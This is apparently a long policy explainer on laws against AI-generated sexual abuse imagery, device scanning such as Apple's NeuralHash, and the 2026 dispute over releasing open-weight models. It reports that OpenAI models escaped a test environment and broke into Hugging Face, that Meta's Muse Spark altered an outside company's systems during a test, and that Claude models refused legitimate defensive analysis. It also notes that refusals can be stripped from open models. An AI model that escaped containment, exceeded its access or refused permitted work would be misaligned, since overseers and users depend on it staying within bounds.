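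Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the new law reduced activity on three forums that carry deepfake pornography. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for such material, closed after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one and followed the forums until September 2025.

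The study estimated what would have happened without the law and the closure. For each forum, it combined other pornographic sections into a comparison group whose activity had closely followed that of the deepfake section before the law. It treated any later gap between the two as the effect of the law and the closure. On one forum, the deepfake section received on average 737 more posts a week than the comparison group, and 111 more new contributors. On 4chan, a board used mostly for requesting fake sexual images received about 3,300 more posts a week. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so its former users alone are unlikely to explain the rise.

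It is less clear that the law or the closure caused the increase. On the first forum, activity began to rise in March, before either event, and Britain was enforcing new duties on websites at about the same time. 4chan had been offline for part of April, which complicates the comparison there. On the third forum, posts labelled "AI-generated" rose, but those labelled "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

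The study also ended before May 2026, when platforms had to start complying with the 48-hour rule, so it measured how users reacted to a new criminal law and the loss of a major site, not whether removal on request works. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the three forums were taking images down. A mainstream social network with staff and advertisers has more reason to comply than an anonymous forum. A victim also benefits if an image disappears from the sites her friends use, even if it survives elsewhere.

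Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets a similar deadline, giving services 48 hours to remove intimate images, and makes individuals criminally liable for failures, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

### Britain's offence of possessing the tool

UK law already prohibited making, possessing and sharing abuse images of children, whether or not AI made them, but it did not prohibit owning a model optimised to produce them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence covers add-ons as well as complete models. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

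The offence applies before anyone has made an image, which matters because a model trained on photographs of a real victim can produce new images of her indefinitely. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some that produced likenesses of known abuse victims.

The wording "made or adapted" excludes a general image model, even if somebody could misuse it. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says that it is targeting people who optimise models to make sexual abuse images of children and does not want to punish developers. An add-on made for adult pornography is a harder case. Its maker may not have meant it for images of children, but a later user could adapt it, and the prosecution would have to show what the file in the defendant's possession had been made or adapted to do.

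A defendant has a defence if he proves that he received such a file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. A hosting company is not liable for a file uploaded by a user if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This protects sites with millions of files from prosecution over one they have never examined, but it gives them little reason to check what users upload.

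The law received royal assent on 29 April 2026. In its briefing *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), the law firm Kingsley Napley expected the law to take effect on 29 June, but in late July the official text still showed section 72 as not in force. No prosecution under the section is publicly known, so its effect cannot yet be measured.

According to the IWF, no US federal law explicitly criminalises such models. The EU is negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute them.

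### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU regulates both the companies that supply AI systems and the people who use them. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Under the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

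Providers of other systems cannot sell them in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against making this material, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The provider of a hosted image generator can comply by refusing requests for such material and monitoring for abuse. The publisher of an open-weight model can filter the training data or train the model to resist misuse, but cannot stop users from fine-tuning it afterwards. The definition of "adequate" will therefore matter most for open models. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

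The ban is easiest to enforce against a company with an app, customers and a bank account. Its application to someone who runs a model at home is less clear. The ban covers use, but the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so that person may instead be liable under national criminal law. It is also unclear whether the ban covers add-ons, because it concerns AI systems and an add-on does nothing until someone combines it with a model and a program. In its guidance on labelling, the Commission treated a model published on its own as a component rather than a system.

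### How police found the suspects

Investigators found Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin engineer with Stable Diffusion on his laptop, through Meta's report on his Instagram account. The appeals court's ruling in his case limits what American prosecutors can do about wholly artificial images kept at home. Prosecutors had charged him under obscenity law, and the possession charge failed because the Supreme Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the state may not punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban private possession of abuse images of real children, because a market for them harms the children shown. A defendant who used an add-on trained on photographs of a real child would be in a much weaker position if the resulting images showed a recognisable victim.

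In Operation Cumberland, police followed the distribution of images. In November 2024 Danish officers arrested the main suspect, who ran a website where people paid a small sum to see abuse images he had made with AI. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that forces in 19 countries had arrested 25 people and identified 273 suspects. These figures do not include convictions. Kamachee and colleagues describe the group as an online community with hundreds of members. The website gave police a list of people to pursue, which they would not have had if each suspect had made images at home and kept them.

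Victims can also expose offenders. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after boys used a nudification app on photographs of them. The IWF reports that 11 boys were found to have made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks on Telegram circulated thousands of fake sexual images of people at more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. The government then made it a crime to possess or view such images, as well as to make or share them.

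People who make these images with a hosted service can be convicted, as the jury's verdict against the Springfield man in June 2026 showed. The known cases involving locally made images provide little evidence about people who never share them, because the police found these suspects through a platform, customers or a victim. Possession offences make it easier to charge a person once officers have his computer, but they give the police no new way to learn that he has a model on it.

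### Searching devices for images and models

A ban on possessing a model does not itself create records about ordinary users, so it is much less intrusive than a rule that every message must be traceable. But the police still have to find the file, and searching a computer exposes everything else on it, including the owner's correspondence, photographs and work. A search based on a mistaken suspicion can seriously harm the person searched.

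The same British law lets border officers require travellers to unlock their devices if they reasonably suspect the devices contain child abuse images. The government says a scan takes about 15 seconds, compares files with a police database of known images and does not copy anything. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent produced useful intelligence, about a third of it relevant to child protection. The sample is small, and the travellers officers chose to ask are not typical of the public.

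The scan can detect only images already in the database. It could find AI-made images that had circulated and that police had recorded, but it would miss one that a traveller had generated the night before. The factsheet acknowledges this limit. If the traveller refuses, without reasonable cause, to unlock the device, officers can arrest him and seize it for a full forensic download, which is far more intrusive than the scan.

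Requiring every phone to search for nudity would raise a different privacy problem, because the check would apply to people whom nobody suspects.

### Testing a model without breaking the law

Bans on abuse images can also obstruct people trying to prevent their creation. A developer would ordinarily have to prompt a model for such images to test whether it will produce them, but creating and possessing the results is a crime. Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools* gives this as the reason for a new British exception that lets approved AI companies and child-safety organisations examine models. The exception also lets approved organisations possess models made for abuse, for example to learn what they can do.

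The Act also contains narrower defences for Ofcom (the communications regulator), the intelligence agencies, and anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. An academic who downloads a suspicious add-on to study it might rely on the last defence. But they would have to prove their purpose in court, so a cautious university may tell them not to download it without official permission.

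The exception permits testing, but the IWF, which had asked for a way to test models, points out that UK law still does not require companies to test their systems before release or to share the results. A developer can already train a model without sexual images, or without images of children, and check, without asking it for anything illegal, that it handles neither subject in a sexual way. That reduces the need for risky tests, though it cannot show what the model will produce after other people have fine-tuned it. An approved tester could test fine-tuned versions too, but only with add-ons that already exist or that the tester is allowed to make.

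## The 2026 dispute over releasing powerful open-weight models

Britain's testing exception covers image models and one kind of abuse. In July 2026 a larger dispute began over language models that might help people break into computers or make biological weapons, and over whether anyone should have to check them before developers publish the weights.

The dispute came after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), more than any other open model at the time, and was nearly as capable overall as the leading closed models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot first offered it as a hosted service. Within days it ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers, but it still planned to publish the weights by 27 July,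 according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The White House accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and the Treasury threatened sanctions, according to ComplexDiscovery, a publication on cybersecurity and legal technology. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

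### The open letter of 24 July

Microsoft organised the industry's response, a letter entitled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the list later passed 270. Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face signed, and OpenAI joined late. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that becomes more valuable when good models are free.

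The economic argument for release is that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying a leading company for every task. Companies that can run the same model compete on price. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can lock them in.

The signatories also argue that open models make people safer. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can be stolen or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Outside researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it.

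The letter concedes that publishers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it still calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of broad restrictions. That standard works poorly for open models, because evidence of harm that appears six months after a release can only affect later releases.

### Amodei's reply

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic, which makes the hosted Claude models, the most prominent company not to sign. Some critics accused the company of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

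Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, since it could train a model in secret for its army. He also fears that individuals will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

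He proposes three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to them because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic case but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can immunize a population that quickly. There is still little evidence on whether AI gives attackers this much help in biology.

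A cybersecurity incident provides a good example in the letter's favour. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked hosted Claude models to help analyse the attack. They refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face completed the analysis with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Hosted providers could solve part of this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face needed help at once.

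### Does a ban bind only the law-abiding?

A common objection to bans on open models is that honest companies would obey them while criminals downloaded the weights from abroad. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, responds to this objection in a Tech Policy Press article, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He opposes banning open models as a category, but wants the government to assess open and closed models alike and outlaw those that fail.

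He points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. To use an outlawed model, a person would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's computers, and US law can reach both. The model might still circulate illegally, but few ordinary companies and users would seek it out.

The size of the largest models supports him. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 40 of the most powerful home graphics cards. Most people who want to use it must therefore pay someone to run it. A company that charges per request can log or refuse requests. A cloud company that only rents out machines knows who the customer is and how much computing they use, but usually not what they run. To find out, it would have to inspect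 the machines its customers rent, including those used by hospitals and banks.

MacCarthy is too confident that a banned model would be hard to get. Image add-ons that Civitai deleted survived on an archive, and anyone who had already downloaded a language model could share it in the same way. A rival government or a well-funded criminal group could also run the model on its own computers.

How much an imperfect ban helps depends on whether it stops the people who would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could easily download it, and a ban makes 800 of them give up. If all 1,000 would have done equal harm, harm falls by 80 per cent. If the 200 who persist are the most skilled and would have caused 90 per cent of the harm, it falls by only 10 per cent. A ban is therefore more useful against common, low-skilled abuse such as fake nudes than against the rare,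 determined attacker whom Amodei has in mind.

The ban also gets weaker as capable models get smaller. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects safeguards on the big companies' models to fail in the long term because people will be able to run cheaper open models on their own computers. To address suppliers abroad, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks. He argues that the United States could encourage this by making safety compliance a condition of selling any model on the American market.

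### Does restriction send users to other suppliers?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued against restriction in *Model Panic* shortly before Kimi K3 appeared. *Model Panic* starts with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to the model so that they could fix flaws first. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same software by running several older open models together.

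This shows that an ability can spread even when one company restricts its own model. It is less clear that the older models were as good as Mythos, because the firms searched software in which Mythos had already found flaws. That is easier than having to choose among millions of programs.

R Street's other example is a US Commerce Department order of 12 June that took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide for 18 days because of fears about cyberattacks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, at about a fifth of the price of leading American models. R Street argues that the order helped Chinese developers and showed customers abroad that Washington can switch off American AI. Z.ai must have prepared its release long before the order, so the order cannot have caused it, and R Street gives no figures for how many customers changed supplier. But a developer in Jakarta or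 Nairobi who had lost a service for 18 days had an obvious reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off.

Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers won markets elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence about competitiveness but weak evidence about misuse. Switching models because of a ban affects safety only when the new supplier has weaker safeguards or the user is an attacker.

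Both think tanks argue mainly against restricting open or Chinese models. Their arguments are weaker against a test that applies to every powerful model, unless testing is so slow or expensive that only the largest companies can manage it. If only America required the test, Chinese publishers could still skip it.

### What one more release adds

People on both sides judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm people could do with the new model that they could not already do with search engines, hosted models and existing open models. Much of the disagreement is about which of these to compare the new model with.

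Open models are close behind hosted ones, though estimates of the gap vary. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at four months, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biological questions models should refuse. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an earlier article by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, put the best open models about 15 per cent behind in performance. R Street says GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models. A small gap in general scores can hide a larger one in a particular skill, such as hacking.

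If hosted models are four months ahead, an open release gives the world no new abilities, but it gives existing ones to people whom a hosted provider would refuse, report or cut off. The added risk from these people is whatever the new model can do better than the best existing open model.

Comparing each model only with the last can miss a large total increase in risk. If the test allows each release to be 5 per cent more useful to an attacker than the one before, then after ten releases the newest model could be 63 per cent more useful than the original (1.05<sup>10</sup> = 1.63), although each passed its test. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai, warn of this and want developers to review the whole trend from time to time.

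OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss in 2025. It delayed the release, trained the model to perform malicious tasks as a test, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Petropoulos and colleagues object that the standard changes as other models are released and that each developer judges its own release.

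### Evidence from cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in cyberattacks using AI since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking programs, originally written to test a client's defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to APIs, the connections through which software uses hosted models. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

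The agency did not say how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resold access, and no published count separates them. Victims see the attacker's traffic, which does not reveal where the model ran. Hosted providers see only their own customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic's misuse reports cannot include attackers who chose other models to avoid being watched. Criminal markets also sell modified models and AI hacking services, as Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports, so the attackers themselves may not know which model they are using.

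The missing figure, the share of attackers who use open models rather than resold accounts, matters because the remedies differ. Hosted providers could stop many attackers who use resold accounts by checking customers more carefully, but only the original publisher could have prevented the misuse of an open model, and only before releasing it. Without that figure, neither side of the July dispute can cite the rise in attacks as proof of what open models add.

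The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. AI let them search faster, more cheaply and without tiring, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. This supports the claim that the added risk has been limited so far, although a large increase in ordinary attacks can still do serious harm.

### Evidence from biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using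 a virus that is harmless to people.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but this difference could plausibly be chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

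The trial does not show that AI is useless to novices. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, so the trial did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory and complete the whole process.

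The models tested are also more than a year old. The researchers switched off the classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so participants had roughly the unrestricted help that an open model gives. If open models were already about four months behind the tested models, they would have matched them by the end of 2025. The trial is therefore a better guide to the open models of early 2026 than to Kimi K3.

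Computer-based tests find much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies, including one in which 57 novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. A model can answer a written question but cannot give someone the manual skill to keep a cell culture sterile. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

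Reflection AI, an American developer that signed the July letter, ran a smaller test before releasing its first open model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 people without a scientific education who had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, which averaged 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most people in both groups scored zero.

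One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But a catastrophic weapon needs only one successful maker, so the person who did best matters more than the typical one, and a single unusual result can't be disregarded as it reasonably could be for most products. The test also had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure how much either model helped.

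### Who wants tests before release

The main participants in the dispute disagree over whether anyone should be able to stop a particular release, but none of them wants to ban open models as a category.

| | Position on tests | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | Support evaluation, oppose premature restrictions | Targeted rules based on demonstrated harm |
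| Amodei | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models | A rule based on test results |
| MacCarthy | Mandatory, with open models included | Failing the government's assessment |
| R Street Institute | Voluntary federal guidelines | The developer's own decision |
| Brookings | Opposes rules that penalise open models | No specific proposal |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Shared standards, stricter for stronger models | Not meeting the standard for its tier |

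*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that testers can give a model questions and computer tasks, ask experts to try to extract dangerous help from it, or compare people who have the model with people who do not. If the model is hosted, they can test the complete service with its filters. If it is open, Tse and colleagues say they must test the worst version a capable attacker could make from it, because anyone can remove the refusals trained into a model once its weights are public.

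Beam refused 64.6 per cent of high-risk biology requests in one test, the second-highest rate among 13 open models. In another test, on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, it answered 61 per cent of questions correctly, more than any other model and about twice the human expert baseline. The refusals may discourage a casual user, but a determined attacker could remove them and still use the model's knowledge.

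### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give different people access at different times. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai could have halted the release at any point before publishing the weights. The delay also gives defenders time to use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it.

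Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of release for models of intermediate risk. They say developers can publish low-risk models immediately but should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as providing a specified level of help with biological weapons. Z.ai helped write these rules and applies them to its own products, so the rules depend on a company's willingness to delay a model when its competitors do not.

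Some abilities might never reach the last stage. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends limiting a model's ability to disguise dangerous DNA orders for all users and giving only certain groups access to some other abilities. A hosted provider can restrict access by checking its customers' identities. An open-weight publisher cannot control who uses a model after releasing it, so it would have to keep the more capable version on its own computers and publish a weaker one.

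### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model has proved unreliable, so researchers have tried to stop models from learning it. Before training, software finds and removes hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, from the training text. Prompting cannot extract what a model never learned, so an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

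According to Tse and colleagues, recent studies found that models trained on filtered data resist later malicious training far better than models given safeguards after training, and perform as well on unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Researchers also do not yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities.

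A training-data filter has to target the right material. Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the 23.8 trillion tokens on which it trained Beam, but it postponed filters for particular dangers until future models. Beam's high score on the pathogen test is therefore no evidence against filtering for biological hazards. A targeted filter could also make a model less useful for beneficial research, because papers that would help an attacker may also help someone developing a vaccine.

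### What the EU and the United States require

The EU's AI Act lets developers publish weights without prior permission, but those who offer models in the EU must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers who use a free and open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of such models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

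The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the company to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as under the marking rules. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market, though for an open model the duties are most useful before publication.

The threshold is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a rough guide to danger. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, so its main training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Later training on 10,500 processors for four weeks could bring the total much closer to the threshold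 or past it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and might need to do so for a small model with specialised knowledge.

The United States has a voluntary review that apparently leaves out open models, according to MacCarthy. He finds this inconsistent because he sees no reason why a plan to publish a model's weights should excuse it from the review a hosted model would face. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. By early December 2026, Congress had not made such reviews mandatory.

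### How far faster patching can replace control

Defenders can still fix the weaknesses a model would exploit, even if nobody can recall the model. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen in the autumn attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June and that there had been no comparable rise in attacks by September. In November, however, the NCSC reported a rise in attacks.

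The number of fixes is also a problem. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI finds flaws faster. For example, if a company learns of 50 serious flaws a year and takes 30 days to fix each, its flaws are open for a combined 1,500 days. If AI raises the number to 150 and each fix still takes 30 days, the total rises to 4,500. To return to 1,500, the company would have to fix each flaw in 10 days, which a hospital with old equipment may not be able to do.

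On 1 December, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two OpenAI models solved the hardest hacking test from Britain's AI Security Institute. It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both models are hosted, so OpenAI can monitor their users. If open-weight models catch up after the usual delay, attackers could have the same ability without monitoring some time in 2027.

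Biology has no equivalent of a software update, but the companies that make DNA to order are a chokepoint. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter screening of these orders, which would work whichever model a customer had used. AI may also weaken this defence. In a computer test of how well models could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software, Kimi K3 scored 46.2 per cent on average and Beam 27.9 per cent. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the test does not show whether a real supplier would have been deceived.

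## Controls built into phones and chips

Release rules cannot affect copies of a model that people already have, and an encrypted messaging service cannot read the files people make with those copies. The device can still read those files. A few companies write the operating systems of most phones and laptops, and a few design the chips, so governments and researchers have proposed building controls into both.

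### Models that come with the device and models that users add

Google and Microsoft, like Apple, include small AI models in their operating systems. They can filter requests to these models or replace the models in an update. Owners can postpone updates, and old phones stop receiving them, but the companies can still change the models on most devices.

They have no such control over a model file that the user downloads, which the operating system treats as data, like a film or a spreadsheet. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run these files on consumer hardware.

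Memory largely determines which models fit on a device. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, plus some working space.

| Parameters | Memory for compressed weights | Device that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | A recent phone |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop or a high-end phone |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
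| 100 billion | 50 GB | An expensive laptop or desktop with 96 GB or more |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | A group of data-centre processors |

A laptop cannot run the models at the centre of the July 2026 dispute, but it can run an image generator like the first Stable Diffusion, which needs only a few gigabytes of memory and can make fake nudes.

Apple could reject iPhone apps that load outside models, but Windows, Mac and Android users can install software from elsewhere. The app stores also miss harmful apps. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* reported a study that used accounts for 13-year-olds and found 135 apps able to sexualise photographs, even with parental controls switched on.

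An operating system could instead search each device for files whose hashes match those of known abuse models. Changing a single number in a model file would defeat an exact match, and the system would have to inspect everyone's files to find the few that match. In 2021, Apple designed a more sophisticated check of this kind for photographs.

### How Apple planned to check photos

Apple's version of client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device, applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, the company's online photo library. It looked for copies of images that child-safety organisations had already identified as child abuse (Apple, 2021).

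The operating system would contain an encrypted list of perceptual hashes, which can still match after small changes to a picture. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its hash using the NeuralHash algorithm and compare it with the list. The cryptography would hide the result even from the phone, which would attach an encrypted record, called a "safety voucher", to the photo.

In effect, each matching photo supplied one piece of a key, and Apple's servers needed a minimum number of pieces, initially 30, to open the vouchers. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches below that threshold. Above it, Apple could see only low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If an employee confirmed that the photos showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the US clearing house, which works with the police.

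The design could find old images that offenders were still collecting. Like the scan at British borders, it would miss newly generated ones.

### The claimed error rate

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that did not show child abuse and got three false matches. A test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced no false matches. To be cautious, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one error per million photos and set the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

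The threshold matters more than the accuracy of the hash. At one error per million photos, someone with 100,000 innocent photos has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match and about a 0.5 per cent chance of two or more. For someone with 5 million innocent photos, Apple would expect five false matches, but the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

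That calculation assumes errors are independent. Someone who keeps 40 nearly identical shots of the same scene could get the same error 40 times, although the employee checking the pictures should notice.

The figure also covers only accidental matches, not deliberate attacks. Researchers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software in August 2021. Within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous people had made harmless-looking images with the same hashes as other pictures and released a tool for making more. To frame somebody, an attacker would have to get 30 such images into the victim's library, defeat a second hash that Apple kept secret on its servers, and fool the employee. An attacker could more easily flood Apple's reviewers with false alarms.

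Offenders could also try to avoid detection. In a study of perceptual hashing, researchers found nearly invisible changes that prevented a match for 99.9 per cent of the images they tested.

### How the list could grow

The main objections concerned what Apple, or a government pressuring it, could do with the system later. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) set them out in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by 14 security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of public-key encryption.

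A government could order Apple to add other pictures, such as photographs of protest leaders. Apple first planned to use hashes only from the US clearing house, but after criticism it promised to include only those that organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments can cooperate, and ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. They also note that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres run by a state-owned company and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

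An attacker could also secretly add a lawful photograph, such as one of the Tiananmen protests, by altering an abuse image until the two had the same hash and submitting it to the organisations that compile the lists. They would see a genuine abuse image and add its hash, and phones would then detect the protest photograph too.

Apple offered to let outside auditors confirm that its list contained only hashes from the participating organisations. But the images are illegal to possess, so the public could not check which images the hashes represented. Apple's human reviewers are a better safeguard, because they would see that a photograph of Tiananmen did not show child abuse. A government trying to find dissidents would also have to make Apple change its review, or replace its reviewers.

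Apple limited the scan to photos uploaded to iCloud, and users could avoid it by turning iCloud Photos off. Abelson and colleagues argue that a small software change would let the same system search every photo on the phone, or text as well.

They cite the precedent of Green Dam, filtering software that China ordered for new PCs in 2009. China advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A flaw let any website a user visited take over the computer.

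Apple delayed the launch and then abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to an earlier post linked from *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). The system never ran, so nobody knows how many offenders it would have found or whether governments would have tried to expand it.

### What a scan on the device reveals

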